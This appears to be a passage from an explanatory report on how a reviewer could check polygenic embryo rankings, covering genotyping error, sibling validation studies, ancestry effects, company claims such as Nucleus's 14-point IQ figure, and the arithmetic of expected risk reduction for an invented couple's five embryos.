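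These figures depend on the assumption that the two errors are independent, although siblings share their parents' phasing mistakes. They also come from very few embryos. The two estimates from array data differ by a factor of eight, so the reviewer needs the error rate of the provider's own method.

The single case from Orchid leads to a similar conclusion. A is at the 19th percentile, B at the 24th and E at the 84th. The largest error that Li and colleagues found, 6.4 points, would be enough to reverse the order of A and B. Bringing E level with A would take an error about ten times as large, which ordinary misreading does not produce.

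Many couples' embryos will have closer breast cancer scores than the invented couple's, which span 65 percentile points. In *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, the median gap between a cycle's highest and lowest breast cancer scores was about 25 percentile points.

### Variants that are missing

A laboratory can read everything correctly and still have no data for some of the variants in the score. The researchers who compared ten children filled these gaps with the population average. This avoids biasing the score up or down, but it removes any difference those variants would have made between siblings.

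Lin et al. (2026) studied how missing variants affect scores for 115 traits, using DNA from six adults whom laboratories had genotyped many times over the years, one of them 106 times. Repeated tests with the same equipment and software gave very similar scores. Missing variants usually changed the scores little, unless one had a large effect on the trait. The DNA came from cell lines and was of high quality, so results from embryo biopsies will probably be worse.

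Their results also show why a repeat test is only a partial check. Software fills in unread positions by comparing the sample with a panel of fully sequenced people, and it cannot fill in a variant that the panel lacks. Every repeat of the test will miss the same variant, so the score will look stable despite the omission.

Lin et al. propose that providers print a quality score beside each polygenic score:

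quality score = variance explained by the variants available / variance explained by all variants in the score

Suppose the couple's report had a quality score of 0.95 for diabetes. The missing 5% of the variance is 0.05 × 0.21, or 0.0105. The difference between two siblings combines two scores, each with half the population variance, so the variance of the missing difference is also about 0.0105. Its standard deviation is 0.10 liability units, which is more than the gap between A and B. If the missing variants were known, they would have about a one in five chance of putting B first. A quality score of 0.95 is therefore enough to rank A above E but not to separate A from B.

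### Running the calculation again

The reviewer should get exactly −0.40 for embryo A from the same genotypes and weights. If the result differs, the provider used a different weights file, software or genotypes, and it should be able to explain which.

The version matters because researchers keep improving the weights, and Lin et al. point out that better weights will necessarily change how people rank. This could affect a couple who collect eggs in two rounds, several months apart. If the provider updates its model in between, the two batches of embryos will have scores from different formulas, and the provider should rescore the older batch before anyone ranks them together.

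The reviewer can then check that the provider's formula converts A's score to the printed 8%. Providers may also adjust scores for ancestry. Li and colleagues, for example, subtract the score expected from ten summary measures of a person's ancestry. Siblings usually have similar values on these measures, so a mistake in this adjustment would tend to shift all five embryos' scores together and change the percentages more than the order. The reviewer should also compare the parents' ancestry with the groups in which the provider tested its score, because the score is less accurate in other groups even when the arithmetic is correct.

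*Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* reports that Genomic Prediction's genotyping is 99.6% accurate and infers that testing the same sample twice will give the same clinical result. That is plausible for the company's early high-risk and normal-risk labels, since few embryos score close to the cut-off. It is less safe for a ranking, where a small change in score can reverse the order of two embryos with similar scores.

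### A second check at birth

If the couple have a child from A, a blood or saliva sample will contain far more DNA than the five cells did. A laboratory can sequence the child's genome directly and score it again. It should use the weights from the original report, because with newer weights a different score could come from either an error in reading the embryo or an improvement in the model.

The identity check is the most decisive part. Siblings inherit different mixes of each parent's DNA, so the child's genome should match the data filed under A almost everywhere and the other embryos' data only in part. If it matches E's file instead, someone has made a mistake, though the match alone can't show whether the laboratory swapped the tubes or the clinic thawed the wrong embryo. The couple would need to know which happened before using their remaining embryos, because if the tubes were swapped,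 the frozen embryo labeled E is the one with the low risk.

Suppose the identity is right but the child's score is −0.20 instead of −0.40. Given the error found for ultra-sparse data, a discrepancy at least that large should occur about 3% of the time. The child's predicted risk would be 12%, and B, with a score of −0.32, should have been ranked first. This assumes B's score was right, but B is still frozen. The birth lets the clinic check only one embryo's score, and checking the others would require taking new cells from them.

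Rescoring also creates a health forecast for a child who cannot consent to it. Li and colleagues did not publish the child's scores, for privacy reasons, and reported only the differences. A reviewer could likewise tell the parents whether the data match without giving them a new list of risks.

### Records that a later review would need

All these checks depend on what the laboratory has kept, and some material runs out quickly. When Li and colleagues wanted to confirm five new mutations with a different sequencing method, they could test the parents and the child but not the embryo, because the first round of sequencing had used up all of the embryo's copied DNA.

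| Record | What the reviewer could check with it |
|---|---|
| Tube labels, with the time and the person responsible for each transfer | Whether A's cells stayed under A's name |
| Leftover copied DNA, if any | Whether a second reading agrees with the first |
| Raw data from the embryos and both parents | Whether the software inferred the genotypes correctly |
| Lists of variants read, inferred and missing | Whether gaps could have changed the order |
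| Software versions, settings and reference panel | Whether the same data give the same genotypes |
| The exact file of weights, with a version number | Whether the same genotypes give the same score |
| Lifetime risk, r² and ancestry adjustment | Whether the score gives the printed percentage |
| The report as issued, with any manual changes | Whether the couple received what the software produced |

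The raw data matter more than the finished scores, because a reviewer who has only the five scores can check their conversion to risks but none of the earlier steps. How long a laboratory must keep each item is a legal question.

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, separates "can we reconstruct?" from "was the decision right?". Only the second question requires outcomes. Solozobov warns that many logging systems store enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process was appropriate. In one of the paper's examples, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for human review, and goes through. It later turns out to be fraudulent. Rerunning the model would give 0.72 again, but would not show whether the score should have been higher or whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold.

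Solozobov developed this scheme for fraud detection and regulatory compliance, but it fits embryo ranking well. An exact replay of A's score would rule out a computing error. To judge the process, the reviewer would also need to know why the provider chose a lifetime risk of 19.9%, what evidence it had that the score works among siblings, and whether anyone told the couple that the scores for A and B were too close to tell apart.

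### Published and proprietary weights

An outsider cannot recompute a polygenic score without its weights. The PGS Catalog, a public database, provides the variants and weights of published scores, along with software for applying them. Companies can keep their weights secret. Orchid falls between the two. Li and colleagues built their scores from public association data with a named method, and the company has published papers describing how it made each one. An expert could use those descriptions to build a similar score, but might not get exactly the same weights.

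In October 2025 Nucleus Genomics announced a more open approach with Origin, a family of nine models that includes one for type 2 diabetes. In Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025), its chief executive, Kian Sadeghi, called the models "open weighted", meaning that researchers could obtain them and build on them. The company's press release, *Genomics Goes Public*, extends the offer to patients, clinicians and other companies. Nucleus says the weights are on its "Genetic Optimization Hub".

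The press release is good evidence that the company announced open weights, but weaker evidence of what anyone can download, because it does not list files, version numbers or licence terms. It also does not establish that customers' reports use the same weights as the public files. A reviewer could test this by scoring a customer's stored genotypes with the public file and comparing the result with the printed report. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), which Sadeghi co-authored, appears to describe the same nine models. Such a paper can help a reviewer judge the model, but the reviewer would still need the weights to repeat the calculation.

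Even a complete set of weights covers only the last step in computing a score. The LessWrong post *an open source repo for embryo selection* introduces a free tool that scores embryos with published weights. Its author calls building such tools "very error prone" because they have to fill in missing variants, adjust for ancestry and reconcile different file formats. The author tested the tool on about 500 people who had posted their DNA data and heights online. The measure of fit between predicted and actual height was 0.3 with a crude method of filling in missing variants, and 0.38 with a better one. The author also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, choose the best published score for each trait, so anyone repeating a result would need to know which score it chose.

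But secrecy need not prevent a review. Lin et al. suggest that every reported score refer to a registered set of weights, and they accept that the weights may be proprietary. A provider could deposit each version with an independent body and print its registration number on the couple's report. A reviewer bound to confidentiality could then run the deposited file on the stored genotypes. This would be enough for the couple's appeal, but outside researchers still could not look for faults in the model that no customer has disputed.

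## Testing the model on adult siblings

Even if a provider reads the right cells and runs the right file, its score may predict very little. The couple don't have to wait until 2072 to find out whether the diabetes score works, because researchers can test it on adult siblings who have medical records. They score each sibling's DNA as they would an embryo's, then check whether the sibling with the lower score is healthier.

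### Why the test needs siblings

A score can predict well among unrelated people for reasons that don't help in choosing between embryos. Some variants are more common in groups of people who also happen to eat differently or earn less. Parents' genes affect the home they provide, so a parent's variant can be correlated with a child's outcome even if the child doesn't inherit it. People also tend to have children with partners like themselves, which links variants that have no biological connection.

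These effects are large for education. According to The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, a critical essay by a geneticist, a score for years of schooling explained 12% of the differences between people in a 2018 study, but only 5% after the researchers accounted for the parents' schooling. Embryos A to E would all have the same parents and much the same home, so the couple can use only the part of a prediction that distinguishes siblings from one another.

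Comparing siblings is also close to an experiment, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of each stretch of DNA at random, whatever the family's income, neighbourhood or ancestry. If siblings with higher scores fall ill more often than their brothers and sisters, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the cause must lie in the DNA they inherited.

Researchers usually fit two equations to the same people:

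outcome = constant + β × score + error

outcome = family's own constant + δ × score + error

The outcome and the score are in standard deviations. In the second equation, each family has its own starting level, which accounts for everything its children share. δ therefore measures accuracy within families, while β also reflects differences between them. The ratio δ/β is the fraction of the effect that remains when comparing siblings.

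This works well for height, which everyone has. For a disease, most pairs add little because both siblings are healthy. Herasight got around the shortage of informative pairs by reconstructing the parents' scores from their children's DNA. The gap between a child's score and the parents' average is also due to chance, so researchers can relate that gap to disease without one ill and one healthy child in every family.

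### How often the score picks the right sibling

Coefficients are hard to interpret, but a simple formula turns a correlation into a hit rate, the share of sibling pairs that the score puts in the right order:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

Here ρ is the correlation between the difference in the siblings' scores and the difference in their outcomes. The formula assumes that both differences are normally distributed, and the arcsine is in radians. If ρ is 0.36, its arcsine is 0.368. Dividing by π and adding 0.5 gives 0.617, so the score orders a random pair correctly about 62% of the time.

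| Within-family correlation ρ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.22 | 57% |
| 0.36 | 62% |
| 0.46 | 65% |
| 0.70 | 75% |

A published δ equals the ρ that the formula needs only if siblings' outcomes correlate at 0.5. If the correlation is 0.3, siblings differ more for reasons outside the score, so a δ of 0.36 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.30 and a hit rate of 60%.

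For a disease, the formula applies to liability, which nobody can observe. A reviewer can instead look at pairs in which exactly one sibling has the disease and count how often that sibling had the higher score. For example, two siblings might have diabetes scores of +0.23 and −0.23, a typical gap for a score with an r² of 0.21. By the method used for the couple's table, their lifetime risks are 24% and 11%. If we treat their outcomes as independent, exactly one sibling gets diabetes in 30% of such pairs, and in 72% of those the sibling with the higher score gets it.

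Earlier scores did less well. Lello, Raben and Hsu (2020), in *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction*, tested 26 scores on tens of thousands of siblings in the UK Biobank. Across diseases, the affected sibling had the higher score in 55% to 65% of pairs. The height score correctly predicted the taller sibling in about 80% of pairs that differed by at least two inches. Counting only pairs with a large difference raises the hit rate, so a reviewer should ask which pairs a provider counted.

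Suppose the couple are right to suspect that their provider's score works only half as well among siblings, so that δ is half of β. The affected sibling would then have the higher score in about 60% of the pairs described above, instead of 72%. About 125 pairs would usually be enough to tell these rates apart.

In the couple's report, every gap between embryos would shrink by the same factor. A would still come first and E last, but A's risk would be 14% instead of 8%, and E's would be 26% instead of 33%. For one disease, then, a loss of accuracy within families gives the couple less reason to trust the percentages or the order, but doesn't support a different order. With a combined index, correcting for the loss could change which embryo comes first if the osteoporosis score loses accuracy among siblings and the diabetes score does not.

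### What the companies found

Most of the published tests come from companies that sell embryo ranking. Genomic Prediction's staff wrote most of Treff, Eccles and colleagues (2020), *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Polygenic Disease Relative Risk Reduction*, and Herasight describes Widen and colleagues (2022), *Polygenic health index, general health, and pleiotropy*, as Genomic Prediction's main validation paper. Moore and colleagues tested Herasight's disease scores, and Cordogan and colleagues include the founder of Nucleus. A fertility hospital carried out the work in Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, with funding from the Chinese conglomerate CITIC and Hunan province rather than from a screening company.

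| Study | Who ran it or paid for it | What they tested | Result among siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treff and colleagues | Mostly Genomic Prediction staff | An index of 11 diseases, 11,883 pairs | Significantly less disease in 15 of 19 comparisons by disease and sex |
| Widen and colleagues | Genomic Prediction | An index of 20 diseases | Significantly less disease for 9 of 20, by Herasight's reading |
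| Moore and colleagues | Herasight | 17 disease scores | No loss of accuracy for 16 |
| Cordogan and colleagues | Authors include Nucleus's founder | Nine disease scores, 40,872 siblings in 18,840 families | Accuracy similar to that among unrelated people for eight |
| Wang and colleagues | CITIC Group and Hunan province | Three breast cancer scores, 184 sisters | Modest accuracy |

Treff and colleagues combined each person's risk scores for 11 diseases into one index. For each disease, they subtracted the person's predicted risk from the population's average risk and multiplied the difference by the years of life typically lost to the disease. They then added up the results. To test the index, they compared the sibling with the better index in each pair with a sibling chosen at random. The siblings with the better index had lower rates of every disease, and the evidence was very strong for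 heart attack, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. For melanoma, testicular cancer and basal cell carcinoma in women, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The paper concludes that selection lowers the risk of all the diseases at once. Its results support this for the common diseases. The study is only indirect evidence for the invented couple, because their ranking uses only a diabetes score, while the study's index combines that score with ten others.

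Herasight, a competitor of Genomic Prediction, gives a harsher account of the 2022 study. It points out that the fall in risk was indistinguishable from zero for 11 of 20 diseases, and that Genomic Prediction still offered screening for several of them, including breast cancer and schizophrenia. But a study can miss a real reduction, especially for a disease that few of the siblings have. The 2020 index, for example, did show a clear reduction for breast cancer. The 2022 result may differ because an index of 20 diseases gives each one less influence over which sibling scores best. A couple worried mainly about breast cancer would need to know how the breast cancer score performs by itself.

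The 2025 studies come closer to what the couple need, because they test each score separately. Herasight's r² exceeds 15% for four diseases: type 2 diabetes, prostate cancer, high blood pressure and Alzheimer's. Only the osteoporosis score lost accuracy among siblings. Cordogan and colleagues report an r² of up to 22.9%, again for type 2 diabetes. Two rival companies have reached nearly the same figure for the couple's disease, and both report that the score stays accurate within families. This is fairly strong evidence that a diabetes score of this quality is possible, but not that every provider has one. Herasight calculates that Orchid's diabetes score has an r² of only about 5%. That corresponds to a hit rate of about 57% on liability, compared with 65% for an r² of 21%.

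Companies also choose which results to publish. Orchid used 18,826 sibling pairs but left out five conditions. It considered schizophrenia and bipolar disorder too rare in the data, and excluded type 1 diabetes, coeliac disease and Alzheimer's because a few variants with large effects make them unsuitable for its method. These reasons are reasonable, but parents who rank embryos on schizophrenia cannot cite this study as support.

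Many of these tests use the same volunteers, since the UK Biobank is the main source of siblings with both DNA and health records. A careful study keeps the siblings out of the data used to build the score, as Treff and colleagues did, so that the score isn't tested partly on the cases used to build it. But if companies keep revising their scores and checking them against the same siblings, the scores may come to fit those siblings unusually well. Kirkegaard, a writer who strongly favours embryo selection, proposes an independent institute that would test published models on its own private sample, so that nobody could tune a score to the test data. He also found that Nucleus's "open" disease models were available only on application, which makes outside testing slower, if not impossible.

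### Intelligence as a harder case

Herasight has also tested a score for general cognitive ability. In 4,642 British sibling pairs, β was 0.41 and δ was 0.36, so 88% of the effect remained within families, with a 95% range of roughly 78% to 97%. In 736 pairs of American children aged nine and ten, 96% remained, but because the sample was small, the true figure could be as low as 70%. Herasight paid for the study, and all its authors are employees with shares in the company.

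Part of the remaining uncertainty comes from the test. The British participants answered 13 questions in a few minutes, and when people took the test twice, their results correlated at only 0.61. Because an embryo's DNA influences ability but not luck on the day, Herasight divides δ by the square root of 0.61 and gets 0.46. The correction is standard, but Kirkegaard objects that it removes only random error. Kirkegaard estimates that only about half of what the short test reliably measures is general intelligence, and that the rest includes narrower skills and familiarity with such tests. A couple who take 0.46 as the correlation with intelligence could therefore be overestimating it.

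*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, by Lin, Procopio and colleagues at King's College London, found a much larger loss. About half of the predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. Scores for height and body mass index lost less. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the teams used different scores. Herasight deliberately left out data on years of schooling, which predict poorly within families. A reviewer can therefore learn little about one company's IQ score from a sibling study of another's.

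Nobody outside Herasight can repeat the main result exactly, because the company withheld the method and the weights. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper for that reason. The editors published it but acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify how much variance the score explains. Herasight added a comparison score built from public data and reports a similar pattern within families. That supports the general claim that cognitive scores can work among siblings, but not the figure for the score Herasight sells.

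Nucleus's newer Vitruvian models also rank embryos by estimated IQ. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), the company projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. The model produced this figure, so it can't count as evidence that the model works. A couple appealing such a ranking should ask for δ and its margin of error, the number of sibling pairs, the cognitive test the siblings took, and proof that the siblings' data wasn't used to build the score.

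Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* describes a small study of 28 families in which researchers used a fairly good genetic score to predict which of the grown children was tallest. They were right in seven families, and in five their choice was shorter than the family average. Picking the tallest of many children is much harder than ordering two. In families of ten, guessing would find the tallest in about three out of 28. The couple with five embryos face a similar problem, because the score is much more useful for avoiding a bad choice than for finding the best one.

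### From adult siblings to embryos

The sibling studies measure how a score performed in people who are already middle-aged or old. The result applies to embryo A only if the same DNA has similar effects in a child born in 2027, whose family may differ from those in the database.

Most UK Biobank participants were born between the late 1930s and about 1970, and grew up with different food, work and medicine. ASRM warns that their diseases may be a poor guide to those of today's newborns. If diabetes became more or less common, that would mostly change the embryos' risk percentages. Their ranking would change only if the relative importance of different variants changed. For instance, if nearly everyone took effective weight-loss drugs, variants that raise the risk of diabetes through appetite would matter less, and those that affect insulin production would matter relatively more. An embryo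 that ranked well because of its appetite variants could then rank lower.

Researchers can already test part of this by building a score from older participants and checking it on siblings born 20 or 30 years later. Herasight came close to such a test for cognitive ability. It found nearly the same δ in middle-aged and older Britons as in American children born around 2007, even though the groups took different tests. That is encouraging, but it covers only one trait and only past generations. Accuracy also varies within a single generation. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi et al., 2020) used UK Biobank data to show that it can depend on people's age, sex and socio-economic status.

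Relying on volunteers can also bias the results, because people who join medical studies tend to be healthier than average. In the siblings studied by Treff and colleagues, 7.4% had type 2 diabetes, compared with an estimated 9.8% of people in the United States, and 8.0% of the women had breast cancer, compared with a lifetime risk of 12.3%. Some of the gap exists because the volunteers may still develop these diseases later in life. Herasight argues that volunteering makes its cognitive results too low, if anything. Both siblings have to join, and people with higher ability are more likely to do so. A sibling with a low score who joins anyway will often have done better than the score predicts, so the pair will seem closer in ability than a typical pair would. This argument is plausible for cognitive ability, but for a disease that keeps people from taking part, such as schizophrenia, the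 bias would depend on who stays away.

The test is less precise for rare diseases because fewer pairs include exactly one affected sibling. With 7.4% affected by diabetes, the 11,883 pairs would include up to about 1,600 such pairs, far more than the 125 needed to detect a halving of the score's effect. If a disease affected 0.5% of volunteers, Orchid's larger sample would include fewer than 190. That might be enough to show that a strong score works among siblings, but probably not to show whether it has lost a third of its strength. A finding of "no significant loss" within families is therefore much more reassuring for diabetes than for a rare disease, and a reviewer should check the margin of error before accepting it.

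### Families of other ancestries

Scores become less accurate the further a person's ancestry is from that of the people whose data were used to build them. Most variants in a score are only near the ones that cause disease, and populations differ in which variants are inherited together. The Infinitesimal cites Privé and colleagues (2022), who tested scores built from British data on other people in the UK Biobank. A score for IQ explained 2.6% of the variance in the British group, but only 0.6% in people from Poland, 0.5% in people from China and 0.6% in people from Nigeria. The drop for Poland is surprising because Poles and Britons are genetically close. The essay's explanation is that much of what the score had picked up was social background.

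Newer scores lose less of their effect across ancestry groups. Among American children, Herasight's cognitive score kept 89% of its effect in Hispanic children and 66% in African American children. Keeping 66% of the effect means explaining 44% as much variance, because the variance explained is proportional to the square of the effect. The score kept 59% of its effect in East Asian children, but that group had only 136 children, so the figure could easily be far off.

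Herasight estimates that the r² of its disease scores falls to about 79% of the European level in South Asians, 59% in East Asians and 28% in Nigerians. If the invented couple were Nigerian, their diabetes score would have an r² of about 0.06 instead of 0.21. Its effect would be roughly half as strong, so A and E would be about 12 percentage points apart instead of 25. This is the same gap as in the earlier example, where the score loses half its effect among siblings. A provider that gave this couple risks of 8% and 33% would be wrong even if its published r² was correct.

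A provider can allow for this by adjusting its percentages or not offering the test. In 2020, Genomic Prediction tested embryos of European ancestry for 11 conditions but embryos of Asian ancestry for only three.

Almost all of the evidence on ancestry comes from unrelated people, and the large sibling tests mainly involve people of European descent. In a rare exception, Wang and colleagues tested three breast cancer scores on 74 Han Chinese women with breast cancer and 110 of their sisters without it. Each healthy sister was already older than her sibling had been at diagnosis, so she had had time to fall ill. The best score used 263 variants and was adapted to East Asian women. Affected women scored higher on it than unaffected women about 60% of the time, with a 95% range of 52% to 68%. This comparison appears to include women from different families as well as sisters. The score probably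 works, but the study is too small to show whether it works well enough to be useful.

### The professional bodies and the replies

Two of ASRM's reasons for advising against embryo ranking are relevant to the model: scores account for only 5% to 10% of the variation in disease, and nobody can assess their long-term accuracy until "those future decades arrive".

Herasight had already answered the first point by publishing an r² of 0.21 for diabetes, tested within families. Both figures can be right, because they describe different products. Herasight puts Orchid's diabetes score at 5%, which is within ASRM's range, as are many scores for other diseases. But that range is now too low for the best scores. On the second point, ASRM is right about children born today, but sibling studies do show how well a score predicts disease late in life for people born earlier. That evidence would be irrelevant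 to today's children only if the biology of diabetes changed almost completely within two generations.

*Clinical utility of polygenic risk scores for embryo selection* (Grebe, Khushf and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case made by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics. It emphasises how often a score is wrong about one person. More than half of people in the top tenth for genetic risk of coronary artery disease are never diagnosed with it, while 16% of those in the bottom tenth are. It also raises the concern that the adults in the databases were not conceived in an IVF laboratory, where conditions might change how genes work.

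Defenders can accept the figures for heart disease, since a ranking is meant to improve the odds, not to give a diagnosis. The concern about IVF is harder to test, but all five of the couple's embryos went through the same laboratory, so an effect common to all of them would raise or lower every risk without changing the order. The College approved its statement in November 2023, before the sibling studies by Moore and colleagues and by Cordogan and colleagues. Those studies weaken the College's objection that few published results support the test's validity, but they do not address its other objection, that no one has shown better health in children born after screening.

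Grebe and colleagues report that the European Society of Human Genetics called embryo ranking unethical and rejected its clinical use. ASRM says the society considers the practice premature, both ethically and clinically. Better evidence could eventually resolve the objection that a test is premature, but a larger sibling study would not persuade someone who thinks ranking embryos is wrong in itself. Herasight's reply concerns the evidence. It says that well-tested scores can meaningfully lower a child's risk of disease, and it blames the harm on companies that sell untested scores, which it likens to palm reading. Its critics largely agree with it about untested scores.

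None of these bodies has said how accurate a score would have to be. An opinion article in Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for when the science is good enough to use on embryos. A reviewer can find that a provider was wrong if it printed an r² of 0.21 and sibling data show 0.10. But if the provider had printed 0.10 from the start and the couple objected that the score was too weak to choose a child by, the reviewer would have no recognised minimum to judge it against.

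## Recomputing the promised benefit

Nobody has set a minimum accuracy for embryo scores, but once a provider has stated an accuracy, a reviewer can calculate, mostly with simple arithmetic, how much benefit the provider can promise. The reviewer needs the score's r² within families, the number of embryos, the chance that a transfer leads to a birth and, for a disease, the lifetime risk. All of these are available before the couple choose an embryo.

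### What choosing the best embryo is worth

IQ is the simplest case because it is a single scale with a standard deviation of 15 points. A score that explains a share r² of the variance among unrelated people explains half as much variance among siblings. The part of IQ that the score predicts therefore has a standard deviation of 15 × √(r²/2) points among one couple's embryos.

The parents then pick the highest of several draws from that distribution. On average, the higher of two draws from a normal distribution lies 0.564 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of three lies 0.846 above it, the highest of five 1.163 and the highest of ten 1.539. Multiplying the two parts gives the expected gain over an embryo picked at random:

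gain = 15 × √(r²/2) × expected maximum of n draws

The returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of embryos from five to ten raises the gain by about a third, and doubling it again to twenty raises the gain by only about a fifth.

For a disease, the same formula gives the expected fall in liability, with a standard deviation of 1 in place of 15. With the diabetes score's r² of 0.21 and five embryos, the expected fall is 0.324 × 1.163, or 0.38 liability units. Embryo A's score is 0.39 below the average of the couple's five embryos, so their scores are about as spread out as the formula predicts.

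### The 14-point IQ claim

In September 2026 Nucleus published a technical document on its Vitruvian models. According to Radar Digital, the IQ model explained about 19% of the variation when the company tested it on siblings. Half of 0.19 is 0.095, whose square root is 0.308, and 15 times that is 4.62 points. For ten embryos, the gain is 4.62 × 1.539, or 7.1 points, compared with the company's figure of 7.2.

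On average, the lowest of ten draws is as far below the mean as the highest is above it, so the expected gap between them is twice the gain, or 14.2 points. The company gives 14.3. For five embryos, the formula and the company both give 10.8. An r² of 0.192 reproduces all three of the company's figures to the decimal, so the small differences are due to rounding. Nucleus's arithmetic is correct, and anyone who doubts the result has to dispute the 19%.

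But the 14.3 points are the difference between the best embryo and the worst, which is more than parents gain. Without the scores, a clinic would choose by appearance, and if appearance carries no information about IQ, it would on average transfer an average embryo. According to Radar Digital, Nucleus's own methodology makes this distinction, though it is easy to miss. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) correctly describes the figure as a difference between embryos. A Startup Fortune article, reprinted in Simplify's company profile *Nucleus Genomics*, has a headline saying the model can "add 14 IQ points", but its text puts the gain with five embryos at about 5. The US advertising industry's review body has recommended that Nucleus change its accuracy claims, and the company will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus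 Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

The formula works equally well on other people's estimates for the best of ten embryos.

| Estimate | r² | Gain by the formula | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, as reported by Radar Digital | 0.19 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| The Infinitesimal, simulation | 0.14 | 6.1 | 6 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 0.33 | 9.4 | 9 |

The simulation of 100,000 families comes from The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The last row comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017. Both treat their r² as the most a perfect score of this kind might reach, not as the accuracy of a real product.

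Nucleus's 19% is above The Infinitesimal's ceiling of 14%. Nucleus may have corrected for noise in the intelligence test, since noise lowers both the measured accuracy and the apparent ceiling. Such a correction raises the promised benefit. Herasight's coefficient of 0.36 among siblings gives 5.9 points for ten embryos, and its corrected coefficient of 0.46 gives 7.5. A reviewer should ask whether the 19% includes a correction and how large it was.

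Five years earlier, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) put the gain at only about 2.5 points in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, citing their own previous work. With five embryos, that corresponds to an r² of about 4%. The formula gives 5.4 points for the same number of embryos at an r² of 19%, so the whole increase comes from the higher accuracy.

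An average gain of this size would be hard to notice in one family. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a child from the top-scoring of ten embryos would have a higher IQ than a sibling from an average-scoring one about 70% of the time. The Infinitesimal points out that when the same person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average. Parents therefore could not tell from their child's test result whether they had received what they paid for, though a real gain of 7 points would still have value, since test noise cancels out over many children.

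### Avoiding the worst or choosing the lowest

For a disease, the benefit also depends on how parents use the ranking. The two main strategies are to exclude high-scoring embryos or to transfer the one with the lowest score, and Lencz and colleagues compared them using the liability threshold model.

With five embryos, excluding only those with scores in the top 2% of the population lowered the risk by less than 10% whenever r² was 0.1 or below. Most batches of five contain no embryo with such a high score, and most people who develop a disease don't have extreme scores. Even with an r² of 0.3, which the paper treats as the highest realistic value for the foreseeable future, this strategy cut the risk of a disease that affects one person in five by only 3%. Excluding more embryos works better up to a point. In many of the scenarios, the reduction is largest when around the top 25% to 50%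 of scores are excluded. It shrinks beyond that because the cut-off often rules out every embryo, which leaves the choice to chance.

Choosing the embryo with the lowest score did much better, roughly halving the risk of diseases that affect up to 5% of people at an r² of 0.1. Even with two embryos, the reduction was about 20% in many scenarios. The researchers also combined real genomes from studies of schizophrenia and Crohn's disease into "virtual" couples and their offspring, and the results agreed with the theory. This tested the mathematics of inheritance but did not measure the health of children born after screening.

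The invented couple's embryos show the same contrast. If the couple chose one of the five at random, their child's risk of diabetes would be 18%, the average of the five risks. Excluding the top 2% would remove none of them, so the risk would stay at 18%. Excluding the top 20% would remove E and lower the average to 14.5%. Choosing A would lower the risk to 8%.

In *What's the use?*, a commentary on the paper, Fletcher, Wu and Lu (2021) draw a pessimistic conclusion from this. They expect most American parents to be willing to avoid a disease but not to pick a "best" embryo, and therefore to favour the strategy that achieves little. The argument is weaker for a single disease. A couple who transfer A because it has the lowest diabetes score are only trying to avoid diabetes, and need not believe that A is the best embryo in any wider sense.

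### A small shift can look like a large reduction

A provider can also present the same benefit in ways that sound very different. If a disease affects 1% of people and screening halves the risk, the relative reduction is 50% but the absolute reduction is half a percentage point, so 200 couples would have to use the ranking to prevent one case. For the invented couple, choosing A over a random embryo gives a similar relative reduction, 56%, but because the disease is common, the absolute reduction is 10 percentage points, or one case prevented for every ten such couples.

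The threshold can make a small change look large. Lencz and colleagues imagine labelling everyone with an IQ below 70 as affected by "cognitive impairment". A gain of only 2.5 points would lift everyone between 67.5 and 70 over the line. They make up about a third of the affected group, so the risk of "impairment" would fall by 33.5%.

The Infinitesimal makes the same point with body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight for height. In its simulation, choosing the best of ten embryos lowers BMI by one or two points but cuts the risk of exceeding the cut-off of 40 by almost 45%. Someone with a BMI of 39.5 instead of 41 counts as a case prevented but would have nearly all the same health problems. Cancer is different, according to the essay, because a person either has a malignant tumour or doesn't, and a small shift in liability can prevent the whole disease.

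The essay also simulated a disease that ranges from severe to mild, as schizophrenia may. For people in the top 1% of liability, it estimated what would have happened if their parents had chosen a different embryo and everything else in their lives had stayed the same. With ten or twenty embryos to choose from, screening mostly made the condition milder. Between 60% and 70% of the replacements were no longer severe cases, but nearly all of those still had a liability in the top 5% of the population.

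Type 2 diabetes lies between these examples. Doctors diagnose it when blood sugar passes a cut-off. A person just below the cut-off isn't in perfect health, but the complications of long-standing diabetes are serious. A reviewer can confirm that the arithmetic supports a promised reduction of 10 percentage points. But the threshold model doesn't address how much better off a child would be in the cases that count as prevented, which is a medical question.

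### Transfers that fail

Lencz and colleagues assumed that every embryo would lead to a birth if transferred. Two of them, Todd Lencz and Shai Carmi, later helped correct that assumption in PEStimate, the calculator that Klausner and colleagues published in 2026. If A is transferred but doesn't lead to a birth, the couple gets no benefit from its low score. The benefit depends on how many of the embryos would lead to a birth, which nobody knows when the parents read the ranking.

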